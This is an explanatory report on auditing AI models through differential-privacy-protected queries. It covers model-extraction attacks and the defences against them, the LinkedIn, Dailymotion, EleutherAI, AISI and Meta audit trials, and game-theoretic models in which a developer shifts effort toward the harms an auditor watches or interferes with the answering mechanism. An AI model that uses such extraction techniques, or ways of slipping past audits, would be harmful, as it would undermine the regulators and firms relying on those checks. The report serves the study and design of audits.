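The count must also include everything the auditor can observe. If the auditor can time each reply to the nearest millisecond within a one-second window, the timing carries up to 10 more bits per answer, or 1,250 bytes over 1,000 answers. According to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), Duddu and colleagues used response times to infer how many layers a neural network had. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a chatbot's refusals can also leak information.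 A mechanism can stop time and length from carrying information by sending every answer at a fixed time and in a fixed length, and it can account for refusals by counting them as one of the possible answers. A yes/no question that the mechanism may refuse has three outcomes, so it counts as about 1.6 bits.

### When the auditor works for a rival

Rival firms or states need to protect technology from each other rather than personal data, and the valuable secrets may be short ones. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, explain that companies treat accurate networks as trade secrets and that reproducing one is expensive. The developer has to collect data, train many models to find a good configuration, and then pay for the final training run. A rival with its own data and computers could skip much of that search if it learned the configuration,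 which takes far fewer bits to describe than the weights do.

Such an auditor also starts with more information. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) counts this "side information", such as knowing a model's architecture or holding similar data, among an attacker's capabilities. A rival government could pool the transcripts of several audits and compare them with its own models, so the developer would have to count the bits revealed by all the audits together. A European regulator has a legal duty to protect trade secrets, but that does little to reassure a developer whose auditor answers to a rival state.

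### The number of queries needed to copy a model

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers rather than stealing the file that holds the weights. Some attackers want to recover the weights or make a copy that gives the same answers, including the mistakes. Others only want a model that does the same job about as well.

Copying a model exactly takes many queries. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They knew the network's architecture, could send any input and saw each output at full 64-bit precision, so the answers came to 24 megabytes, about 30 times the size of the weights. Even for this small network, a 2-kilobyte limit on the answers would have leaked only a quarter of one percent of the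 weights. If the attack also needed 30 queries per weight on a model with 500 billion weights, it would take 15 trillion queries.

Copying a model's ability can take far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues report that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 queries, for less than a dollar. In 2025, Wang and colleagues themselves copied text classifiers built on the language models GPT, BERT and XLNet. The copies predicted about as accurately as the originals, and making them took only 5% as many queries as there were examples in the originals' training data.

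At that ratio, a rival could use 5,000 queries to copy a model trained on 100,000 files. If yes/no decisions were informative enough for this, the answers would total 625 bytes, well within the 2-kilobyte limit. A limit on bits can therefore keep a large model's exact weights secret while still letting a rival copy a narrow skill through the audit.

Training a new model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can also work on models that write text. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model, a structurally simple kind, in polynomial time. The proof doesn't establish how many queries a current chatbot would take, but a chatbot's long replies carry far more information than a classifier's labels.

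According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), confidence scores and other detailed outputs make extraction easier, though an attacker who sees only labels may still succeed with more queries. An auditor who needs only a rate can do without most of this detail. Recording whether the model flagged each of 1,000 test claims takes 1,000 bits, but recording the number flagged takes only 10. Explanations, by contrast, add detail. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) warns that explaining a decision can reveal the model's decision boundary, and examines adding noise to both the training and the explanations.

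### Noise near the decision boundary

When an auditor does need individual decisions, the developer can try to make them less useful for copying. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, adapt differential privacy for this purpose. A copier learns most from cases near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input turns "cleared" into "flagged". BDPL, short for boundary differentially private layer, adds noise only there. For each query to a yes/no model, it does the following:

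1. If the same query has come before, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the decision, then raises and lowers each input value by a fixed distance Δ to see whether the decision changes.
3. If the decision never changes, it returns the true decision.
4. If it does change, it keeps the true decision with probability 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε), reverses it otherwise, and stores the result.

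With ε = 0.01, the mechanism reverses 46% of the decisions near the boundary. The ε here limits what an attacker can conclude from two noisy answers about whether the two true decisions are the same; it doesn't compare two datasets. If the odds that the decisions are the same were even beforehand, they stay within a factor of e^ε of even.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two small models, a logistic regression and a neural network with 20 hidden units, each trained once on data about mushrooms and once on data about incomes. For cases near the boundary, the layer lowered the copy's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points. Ordinary users still got the true decision more than 80% of the time in three of the four tests. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* later extended the method to models with more than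 two classes.

The definition covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary precisely no matter how many queries they send. An attacker could send 800 slightly different queries from one small area on the flagged side of the boundary. The stored answers don't help, because no query repeats. Each answer gives the true decision 53.5% of the time on average, so a majority vote over all 800 is right with a probability of about 98%.

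An auditor also has good reasons to query near the decision boundary. Suppose the benefits model also used income, and the regulator wanted to know whether a difference of a few euros changes the decision. For two such claims near the boundary, the noisy answers would differ 50.25% of the time if the model treated the claims differently and 49.75% if it treated them alike. The regulator would need about 62,000 such pairs to distinguish these rates reliably. Averaging over many similar claims would be quicker, but a copier uses the same method.

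Xian and colleagues prove a more general version of this conflict, under simplifying assumptions, for a defence that replaces the answers in such a zone with coin flips. The copy then agrees with the original, on average, as often as the noisy answers do, so if users get the true decision 90% of the time, the copier does too. BDPL did better at first. With 1,000 queries, users got the true decision about 90% of the time and the copier about 62%. Xian and colleagues attribute the gap to the copier's lack of data at that stage.

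### Noise that adjusts to the attack

Two papers from 2020 report attacks on BDPL that repeat queries and average the answers. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests the attack on logistic regression models trained on three datasets. Yan and colleagues used four datasets and also attacked neural networks. The figures below show how often the attacker's copy of the model agreed with the original. Random guessing would agree with a balanced yes/no model 50% of the time.

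| Test | Defence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1,000 queries | BDPL | 61–67% |
| Li and colleagues, 20,000 queries | BDPL | 88% |
| Yan and colleagues, many repetitions | BDPL | over 80% |
| Yan and colleagues, many repetitions | Adjusting noise | 50–60% |

*Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) adds that the layer fails against this kind of attack if it doesn't store its answers. Zheng and colleagues' original BDPL design does store them, so the figures are a fairer test of fixed noise than of that design.

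Yan and colleagues proposed the defence in the table's last row. A monitor estimates how much information about the training data the answers have conveyed so far, and the mechanism lowers the ε of each new answer as the total approaches a limit. In one test on a spam filter, the owner set the limit at 60%. The monitor gave a warning after about 800 queries, when the copy already agreed with the original 70% of the time. An older monitor took about 1,700 queries, and agreement had reached 90% by then. Yan and colleagues concede that their method slows extraction but doesn't stop it, and that it works less well for models with many inputs. The monitor also can't distinguish a thorough auditor from a thief, since both collect information, so an auditor would get the noisiest answers late in the search.

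Li and colleagues' defence sorts queries into random groups and gives each group a different, unpredictable amount of noise. They prove that it is (ε, δ)-differentially private, but only for training sets that differ in one record. Separate constraints protect the model's coefficients by making the noise large enough to distort them.

Wang and colleagues explain that independent noise does so little because copiers can average it away. They recommend noise that depends on the queries, such as noise that stays correlated over long sequences of answers. For a common copying method and a model with two inputs, halving the copier's squared error takes four times as many queries with independent noise, but could take 1,000 times as many with strongly correlated noise.

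However, an auditor who computes a rate from individual answers also averages them. Suppose each answer is a risk score with noise of 10 percentage points. Over 1,000 answers, the error in the average is about 0.3 points if the noise is independent, but about 7 points with the strongly correlated noise, ignoring constants. The auditor avoids the larger error only if the mechanism computes the rate from the true scores and adds noise once.

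Other defences distort answers only when a query looks suspicious. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes several and warns that developers must calibrate the noise carefully to keep the model useful. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most existing defences are much less effective against realistic queries because they expect attackers to send inputs unlike those of normal users. In an audit, such a defence could give distorted answers to a regulator testing rare kinds of claim and accurate ones to a copier who sent ordinary claims.

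### Privacy that depends on distance

Treating the whole model as one record fails because it makes every pair of models equally hard to tell apart. Metric differential privacy, which *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022) defines, relaxes this. It requires a distance d(s, s′) between any two secrets s and s′, and for every set Z of outputs,

Pr[M(s) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε·d(s, s′)) · Pr[M(s′) ∈ Z].

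Similar secrets remain hard to distinguish, but distant ones may be easy to tell apart, which suits a regulator who wants to detect large violations and doesn't need the details.

Suppose the distance between two models is the difference between their false-positive rates in percentage points, and ε is 0.5 per point. Laplace noise with a scale of 2 points is then enough. The law allows a rate of 5%, and the regulator raises an alarm if the noisy rate exceeds 9.6%. A model exactly at the limit sets off the alarm 5% of the time, a model with a rate of 6% sets it off 8% of the time, and a model with a rate of 15% sets it off 97% of the time. When the whole model counted as one record, the model with a rate of 15% set off the alarm at most 14% of the time. Two models with the same rate produce identical distributions of answers, so this query reveals nothing else about their design.

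The values of ε still add up over several answers, so 54 such rates would bring the total to 27 per point. If the auditor can submit any program, the problem is harder because the developer needs a distance between whole models. The difference between their weights is a poor choice, since reordering the units in a layer can change the weights greatly without affecting any decision, while a tiny change to one weight may reverse many decisions. Distant models are also easy to tell apart, so a rival could still learn broad facts such as a model's approximate size. For weights, the idea is still a proposal without a tested mechanism.

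### Comparing groups without copying the model

An auditor can also choose queries that reveal less. Ajarra and Basu observe that some auditing methods first reconstruct the model and then measure the copy's fairness, which makes the audit an extraction attack. With their alternative, called a bias probe, the auditor learns only how the model's decisions compare between groups. The auditor picks informative cases from a pool of unlabelled examples, then uses them to estimate the largest gap between any two groups and identify the kinds of case where that gap is greatest.

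In the experiments, the auditor estimated the gap accurately while several different models were still consistent with all the answers. The protection depends on how many models remain. If the answers narrow 1,000 equally likely models down to 20, they have revealed 5.6 bits of information, and a rival who guesses among those 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

Ajarra and Basu also prove that selecting a limited set of such comparisons that would identify every candidate model is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently in all cases. The proof concerns only the worst case, and a rival might still easily work out one particular simple model.

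## What have audits through privacy-protected queries shown, and what was out of their reach?

In 2023, four outside researchers queried the recommendation logs of LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion without seeing any records. The trial came out of the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies joined after a terrorist live-streamed an attack on two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Members had promised to review algorithms that might lead users to extremist content, but they had trouble agreeing on how outsiders could examine them. OpenMined built the trial's software, a library called PySyft. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023.

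### Queries at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The main accounts of the trial come from OpenMined and its partners. The trial's technical report has four authors, and a later paper, *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), lists all four as affiliated with OpenMined.

LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, an open-source project that makes differential privacy software, each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to use this software, and its data managers set a privacy budget for each query.

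Dailymotion supplied 10 million video recommendation records. According to Wagh and colleagues, it chose to have its staff approve every query by hand instead of requiring differential privacy. But OpenMined's case study for the UK government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, describes all queries at both companies as differentially private. Wagh and colleagues give more detail, but they also call one of the Dailymotion calculations differentially private, so it is unclear how much noise was in the answers the researchers received from Dailymotion.

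Even for LinkedIn, Wagh and colleagues don't give ε, δ or the total privacy loss across all queries. OpenDP doesn't specify whether the guarantee protects a single row or all of a user's rows. The difference could be large, because a user with 100 sessions has 100 rows.

At LinkedIn, Wagh and colleagues found that posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of US employment would suggest. They present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. However, the comparison may only reflect who posts on LinkedIn. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an auditor would have to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

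The Dailymotion results are more informative about the algorithms. Dailymotion gives each video a "suggestiveness" score for sexual and violent content. Its main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range, while two others recommended only videos with scores below 0.5. Beers and Toner report that, overall, Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

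The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the algorithms spread their recommendations across items. The coefficient is 0 if every item is recommended equally often and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all the recommendations.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
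| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The gap between LinkedIn's two algorithms is about as large as the margins of error. The comparison between platforms is also rough because LinkedIn's log contained only the top post from each session.

None of these results shows whether recommendations lead people to extremist content, which was the question behind the Christchurch Call. In *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, OpenMined relays the report's suggestion that future studies add other data sources to learn more about real-world effects.

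### How adaptive the trial was

The researchers' queries built on earlier answers. According to OpenMined's UK case study, the first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms so that the others could design their projects around those statistics.

At LinkedIn, the mock data formed a neat bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real data had long tails and many outliers. Programs that the researchers had developed on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the real log, and the researchers had to make a series of further queries to learn what the real data looked like.

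Long tails are a particular problem for differential privacy because the noise in an average depends on the largest value a record may have. Suppose an auditor caps view counts at 100 because no mock record exceeds that number. If real counts go up to 10,000, the mechanism will reduce every count above 100 to 100, and the average will be too low. Raising the cap to 10,000 avoids this but makes the noise 100 times larger.

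Wagh and colleagues don't report the number of queries or rounds, or any holdout to guard against overfitting. For simple rates, the risk of overfitting was small because the log was large. If the analyst from the coin-flip example sent 1,000 queries about 70 million independent rows, the final rule would look only about 0.1 percentage points better than it was. But rows from the same user aren't independent, and a search through small groups would use far fewer rows.

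The trial supports the claim that companies willing to take part can answer statistical questions they have approved. This is narrower than OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Beers and Toner point out that the companies could refuse any question, and they suggest that legislation could oblige unwilling companies to cooperate with important research.

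LinkedIn was also an unusually well-prepared partner, because it already ran interactive querying with a privacy budget as an established commercial service before anyone tried it there for an audit. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which gives marketers noisy statistics about how members engage with content. It enforces a strict privacy budget, and its guarantee covers each user rather than each row.

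### Two trials that relied on other protections

In the training-corpus trial mentioned earlier, EleutherAI held more than 200,000 documents that an outside evaluator could not see. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a private collection that the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied about three biological agents, fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator used mock data to write a keyword search program, which EleutherAI reviewed and ran on the real corpus.

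The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary. It reports no use of differential privacy, so the protection came from people checking the program and its results.

The search worked well for *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium. It found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. For respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), it found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it returned were relevant. The organisers could calculate these figures because they knew which documents were about the agents. Nobody would know this in a real audit, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to test their methods elsewhere first.

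Noise would have been acceptable in the number of flagged documents. At ε = 0.5 the error rarely exceeds 6, which matters little in a count of 60. But the RSV search returned only about seven relevant documents, and an error of 6 would make that figure useless. EleutherAI also suggests that a developer could release some documents to help an evaluator understand why a search went wrong, and a noisy count can't replace reading those documents.

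Beers and Toner describe a test of a different arrangement. The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read. The institute did not see the model's weights, and Anthropic did not see the questions. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

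This was a rehearsal with a public model, GPT-2, and public questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours, though Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work. The enclave protected the evaluation's inputs, while the two sides controlled its outputs by approving the code. Beers and Toner don't report any noise in the results.

### Meta's reports on housing ads

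Meta uses differential privacy in compliance reports that a legal settlement requires, but the outside reviewer can't choose the queries. In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discrimination in housing ads. Meta agreed to run a system that adjusts its bids for ad space so that the people who see a housing ad resemble the people who were eligible to see it.

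The settlement measures the remaining mismatch as "variance", the share of an ad's impressions (the times it appeared on someone's screen) that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. For example, if men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance below set thresholds for a certain percentage of ads.

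Meta (2023) announced that it would add differential privacy noise to the aggregate demographic measurements in its Variance Reduction System (VRS). *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm Guidehouse, describes the noise Meta adds to counts by race or ethnicity, which Meta estimates from surnames and postal areas. For an ad with 300 impressions, a variance of 5% is 15 impressions, so a small amount of noise can change whether the ad passes.

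Guidehouse identified two ways the noise could improve Meta's results. If more ads are just above a threshold than just below it, noise will push more of them under the threshold than over it. Meta also changes negative noisy counts to zero, which can reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions. Guidehouse found that ads weren't clustered above the threshold in this way between May and August 2024, and it considered the zeroing reasonable. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 85.5% had a variance by estimated race of at most 10%, above the required 81%.

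Guidehouse recalculated all eight of Meta's compliance figures and got exactly the same results. It had no data more detailed than the totals Meta supplied for each ad, so it could confirm that Meta had done the final calculation correctly, but not that the totals were right. Some impressions were missing, partly because Meta left out ads whose audiences were too small for differential privacy. Guidehouse calculated that these gaps couldn't have changed the outcome.

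Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, argue that the noise makes Meta's figures even harder to verify. They instead ran their own test as ordinary advertisers, buying pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system applied and one without. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. Guidehouse couldn't have discovered this from Meta's reports, which contain no information about costs.

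### A four-step design for auditing platforms

The test with paired ads shows what outsiders can learn without a platform's help, but it can't directly reveal how the platform scores each user. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose giving auditors limited access to those scores. They focus on the relevance estimator, the part of a platform that predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or an ad. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform favours men when it decides who sees an engineering job ad. The audit would have four steps:

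1. The auditor uploads the ad and two lists of users, one of men and one of women. They may be volunteers, or a random sample that the platform provides.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user. It holds temporary factors constant, such as the time of day.
3. For each list, the platform counts how many users received each score, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
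4. The auditor checks whether the scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

For job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compare only users who are qualified for the job. They call the algorithm fair if, for every possible score, the share of qualified people who receive that score differs by no more than a small amount between any two groups. The auditor supplies the gender and qualification data, so the platform doesn't have to collect it. The platform also doesn't have to hand over its code, weights or training data.

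They prove that the noise increases the number of people needed for a reliable audit by a factor of about 4 in typical cases, and by at most 6.34. The noise is often very small. For a group of 1,000 people and ε = 1, its standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, while the sampling error can be as high as 1.6 points. The formal guarantee requires the larger sample, but an actual audit might achieve the same accuracy with fewer people.

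The result applies to a single query about one measure of fairness. An auditor would probably want to test many ads on the same volunteers, and each test would use some of the privacy budget. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann leave open how to divide the budget among queries and how often to renew it.

If 100 ads shared the budget of ε = 1 from the earlier table, each count would have noise of 53.5. In a group of 1,000, that is more than 5 percentage points, enough to hide a modest bias. The auditor could recruit new volunteers for later tests, but this would make the audit more expensive.

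No platform implemented the design in the study. The design requires the platform to run the same algorithm for the auditor as for its users and to report the scores truthfully.

### Simulated audits with noisy error counts

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how noise affects audits of models that make yes/no predictions. One model predicted who would reoffend within three years, using public data on 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The other predicted who had public health insurance, using public data on 221,702 people in New York State. The researchers trained each model on 70% of its dataset and used the rest for audits, repeating this with 100 random splits.

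In the privacy experiment, the auditor received only a confusion matrix for each racial group. This table counts the correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" predictions. The simulated organisation added Laplace noise to each of the four counts, with ε between 0.01 and 10. The auditor used the noisy counts to calculate differences between the groups.

With 1,000 records, the results were reliable when ε was about 0.5 or higher. With more than 5,000 records, an ε of 0.05 was enough. The size of the noise explains this pattern. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference in the rate of "yes" predictions between two groups of equal size, assuming each rate is close to 50%.

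| Records | ε | Error from noise | Error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 11.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |

With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, the small sample is a bigger problem for the auditor than the noise added for privacy. In another experiment, without noise, Zaccour and colleagues found that when the true difference was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to the wrong group.

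Auditors who received individual records didn't necessarily get better results. If the organisation removed one important piece of information before the auditor ran the model on the records, the audit could reach the wrong conclusion. Noisy counts can therefore be more useful than incomplete records when a few counts can answer the question.

Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only such counts, in the form of confusion matrices, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

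The simulations tested a fixed set of counts, not a long series of adaptive queries. If the auditor split the same people in ten other ways and requested matrices with ε = 0.5 for each split, the total ε would rise from 0.5 to 5.5 under basic composition. The racial groups were also large, each at least a fifth of the dataset. The results are good evidence that an auditor can measure a known disparity under differential privacy, but they don't show that an auditor could find an unknown one in a small group.

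### Finding the worst-affected group

An auditor who doesn't know where to look could request a noisy count for every group, but this is wasteful if only the worst one matters. With private selection, the mechanism compares all the groups and releases only the name of the winner. The standard method is the exponential mechanism, which gives each group a score and chooses it with probability proportional to

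e^(ε × score / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. Groups with high scores are far more likely to win, but no single record can change the probabilities much. The privacy loss is ε, however many groups there are.

The exponential mechanism can get the same result by adding a random number to each score and choosing the highest. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. In the TWIML AI podcast *Practical Differential Privacy at LinkedIn with Ryan Rogers*, Rogers explains that this also works for a list of the top k items. The software adds the noise once and reports the k highest results, instead of running the exponential mechanism k times.

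In the benefits log of 10,000 legitimate claims, combinations of one, two or three of the ten yes/no facts define 1,160 groups. The regulator could score each group by how many wrong flags it has beyond the normal 5% of its claims. One record changes this score by at most 1. With ε = 1, the chosen group's score has a 95% probability of being within about 20 of the highest score.

By comparison, publishing all 1,160 counts with the same ε and δ = 10⁻⁶ would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 71 to each count, because every claimant belongs to 175 groups. The largest of these errors would be over 200, so the group that appeared worst could easily be the wrong one. Once private selection has found a group, the regulator can use more of the privacy budget to measure its rate.

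The choice of score determines which problems the regulator finds. A group of 5,000 people with a 6% rate of wrong flags has 50 more wrong flags than normal. If the model wrongly flags all 40 members of a small group, the excess is only 38. The mechanism is therefore more likely to select the large group.

The regulator could use rates as scores instead, but one record can change the rate in a group of 40 by 2.5 percentage points. If the smallest group has 40 members, the chosen group's rate may be as much as 50 points below the highest. If every group has at least 1,000 members, it may be up to 2 points below. Private selection reduces the privacy loss from searching many groups but doesn't make small groups easier to study. The regulator still has to account for having searched many groups when deciding whether the chosen group's rate could be due to chance.

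### Which questions suit noisy answers

The trials and calculations suggest that auditors can sort their questions by how much a single record could change the answer.

| Question | Most that one record can change the answer | Result with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What share of 10,000 legitimate claims did the model flag? | 0.01 percentage points | Accurate |
| How far apart are the rates of two groups of 5,000? | 0.02 points | Accurate |
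| Which of 1,160 groups has the most excess wrong flags? | 1 flag in each score | Finds large excesses |
| What is the rate in a group of 40? | 2.5 points | Shows only very large disparities |
| Did the chatbot ever explain how to make a weapon? | From no to yes | Can't reveal a single case |
| Why did the model flag Mr X? | The whole answer | Doesn't work |
| What did the chatbot tell this user? | The whole answer | Doesn't work |

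*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about social media. It proposes that platforms let researchers send queries with privacy budgets between ε = 1 and ε = 10, for example to find out whether posts reach some demographic groups less often. It describes this method as unsuitable for studying individual moderation decisions, and warns that noise can hide small but meaningful effects on minorities.

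Rare dangerous outputs are especially hard to detect because a larger log doesn't help. Suppose a chatbot gave users instructions for a weapon in three conversations, and the auditor requests a count with ε = 0.5. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will detect the problem only 22% of the time. They would need about ten such conversations to have a 95% chance of detection, regardless of the log's size. If all ten came from one user and the guarantee covered users rather than conversations, the mechanism would have to hide all ten.

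An auditor can instead look for dangerous outputs by sending test prompts to the model, as in the enclave trial. This reveals nothing about users' conversations, so it requires no noise to protect them. But the auditor learns only how the model responds to those prompts, and may miss what caused a failure in ordinary use.

To understand a single incident, an auditor usually has to read the conversation and find out what happened before and after it. The developer could remove names or ask the user for permission, but neither gives the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Dailymotion chose manual approval, which allows such exceptions because a person can decide that a case is important enough to justify one.

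A privacy budget for the log doesn't protect the weights when auditors inspect the model's internals. EleutherAI suggests extending its approach to weights and internal activity, with the developer reviewing each program. The developer would then have to judge what each result reveals.

### Auditors inside the company

A developer could let a few auditors answer some of these questions by giving them access similar to its employees'. A contract would set out what the auditors may examine and publish, and the developer could redact confidential information from their reports.

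OpenMined's UK case study lists on-site access among the traditional ways to audit a model. The drawback of on-site access, according to the case study, is that auditors must follow the owner's policies, which limit who can do the work, where and when.

Access of this kind relies on contracts and redaction instead of noise. An auditor with permission to read internal records can examine one incident in detail, ask follow-up questions and get exact answers without using up a privacy budget. But no mathematical limit applies to what the auditor learns or could later reveal, so the developer has to trust each person it admits. It can trust a few specialists much more easily than every university group that wants to study its system.

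A query system with a privacy budget can serve people the developer doesn't know, as long as a single budget covers all of them. Auditors inside the company could make such a system more credible by comparing the noisy figures given to outsiders with the original records, if their agreement allowed it. Guidehouse was unable to make this comparison at Meta.

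## How can a developer or faulty software weaken a privacy-protected audit?

The guarantees described so far assume that the answering mechanism works as intended and that the developer doesn't react to the audit. But a welfare agency that knows which groups the regulator will measure precisely can improve the model for those groups and neglect the others. If the agency runs the mechanism itself, it can also interfere with the answers. Even an honest agency may use software that adds the wrong noise.

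### A developer who knows where the auditor is looking

Burnat and Davidson model the developer's reaction as a two-move game. The auditor has a limited privacy budget and limited capacity to follow up on results. It moves first, announcing how it will divide both among a fixed set of harm statistics, such as the excess rate of wrong flags in each group. The developer sees the plan and then decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm.

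The observability of statistic j is π_j · α_j(ε_j), where π_j is the statistic's share of the follow-up and α_j rises from 0, when noise hides everything, towards 1 as ε_j grows. The developer minimises the cost of its effort plus the sum of the remaining harms, each multiplied by its observability. It therefore works hardest on the harms that the auditor observes best.

The auditor wants to minimise the "observability gap". For each statistic, this takes the harm that remains after the developer's response and multiplies it by the importance of that harm to society and by the observability it lacks. The gap is the sum of the results:

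B_w = Σ w_j · (1 − π_j · α_j(ε_j)) · g_j,

where w_j is the importance and g_j the remaining harm. Observability is a score, not a probability, so the gap is not the expected amount of undetected harm.

Burnat and Davidson give an example with three statistics, which could be the wrong flags in groups A, B and C. Each group starts with one unit of harm, but harm to A counts three times as much. The total ε is 3, and α_j is 1 − e^(−ε_j). Effort m on a group multiplies its harm by e^(−m) and costs m²/2.

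| | Uniform split, each group | Welfare-aware split, A | Welfare-aware split, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 each |
| ε | 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 each |
| Observability | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.05 each |
| Remaining harm | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.95 each |

The gap is 3.308 under the uniform split and 2.742 under the welfare-aware one, a reduction of 17%. Most of the reduction comes from observing group A better. The remaining harm, weighted by importance, falls by only 5%. Without the weights, it rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, because the developer does less for groups B and C. The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the weights. Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor with commercial ties to the industry could misuse the weights, and they suggest independent scrutiny.

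An audit can also have a worse outcome if the developer reacts to it than if the developer ignores it. Suppose two equally important groups start with 10 units of harm each, and the agency has the resources to reduce both to 3.7. If observability is 0.5 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, the agency's best response under the same formulas leaves 2.7 units in the first and 5.8 in the second. Total harm is 8.5 instead of 7.4, and the gap is 6.5 instead of 5.2. Burnat and Davidson prove that the reaction always widens the gap in a class of two-group cases like this one, but it can narrow the gap in other cases.

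They also show that dividing the budget in proportion to the initial harm isn't always best. If two groups suffer equally but one statistic becomes informative at a lower ε, moving some of its budget to the other statistic can reduce the gap.

### What the simulations show

Burnat and Davidson's search method, Strategic Private Audit Design (SPAD), adjusts the split step by step while predicting the developer's response. In simulations with total ε between 0.5 and 5, it reduced the gap by 5–14% compared with a uniform split when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. In the unequal case, it did 13–20% better than a split proportional to the welfare weights. At the smallest budget tested, the methods performed about equally well.

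These results come from invented harms and costs. The game is played once, the developer responds perfectly to an announced plan, and the auditor knows what it costs the developer to reduce each harm. Burnat and Davidson have no evidence that real developers behave this way. A regulator who investigated only some groups would create the same incentive even with exact counts, so the problem doesn't depend on noise.

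### If the auditor can choose later queries

The model covers a fixed list of statistics, so any implications for adaptive queries are inferences. Neither an adaptive auditor nor the developer knows in advance where most of the budget will go, which could help the auditor.

Suppose that, in the three-group example, the regulator waits until the agency has chosen its effort, then picks one group at random and spends the entire budget and all the follow-up on it. That group's observability is 0.95, so each group's observability averages 0.32, compared with 0.21 under the uniform split. This gives the agency a reason to do more for every group, and the average gap falls to 2.67, below the 2.742 of the welfare-aware split. But two times out of three, the regulator learns nothing about group A.

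However, a developer may be able to predict an adaptive search. In the earlier ledger for a log of 100,000 claimants, the regulator started with 20 counts, each with noise of 150, and then followed the largest disparity. An agency that knew this could tolerate 100 extra wrong flags among 500 people who filed on paper. This would raise the group's wrong-flag rate from 5% to 25%, but the increase would be smaller than the noise in any first-round count. The regulator could make this riskier for the agency by reserving some of the privacy budget for groups chosen at random.

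### Who sets ε and who runs the mechanism

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the developer can't alter the answers. A regulator or a trusted audit service runs the mechanism, or can at least verify that it runs correctly. Burnat and Davidson say their results don't hold if the developer controls a mechanism that nobody can check.

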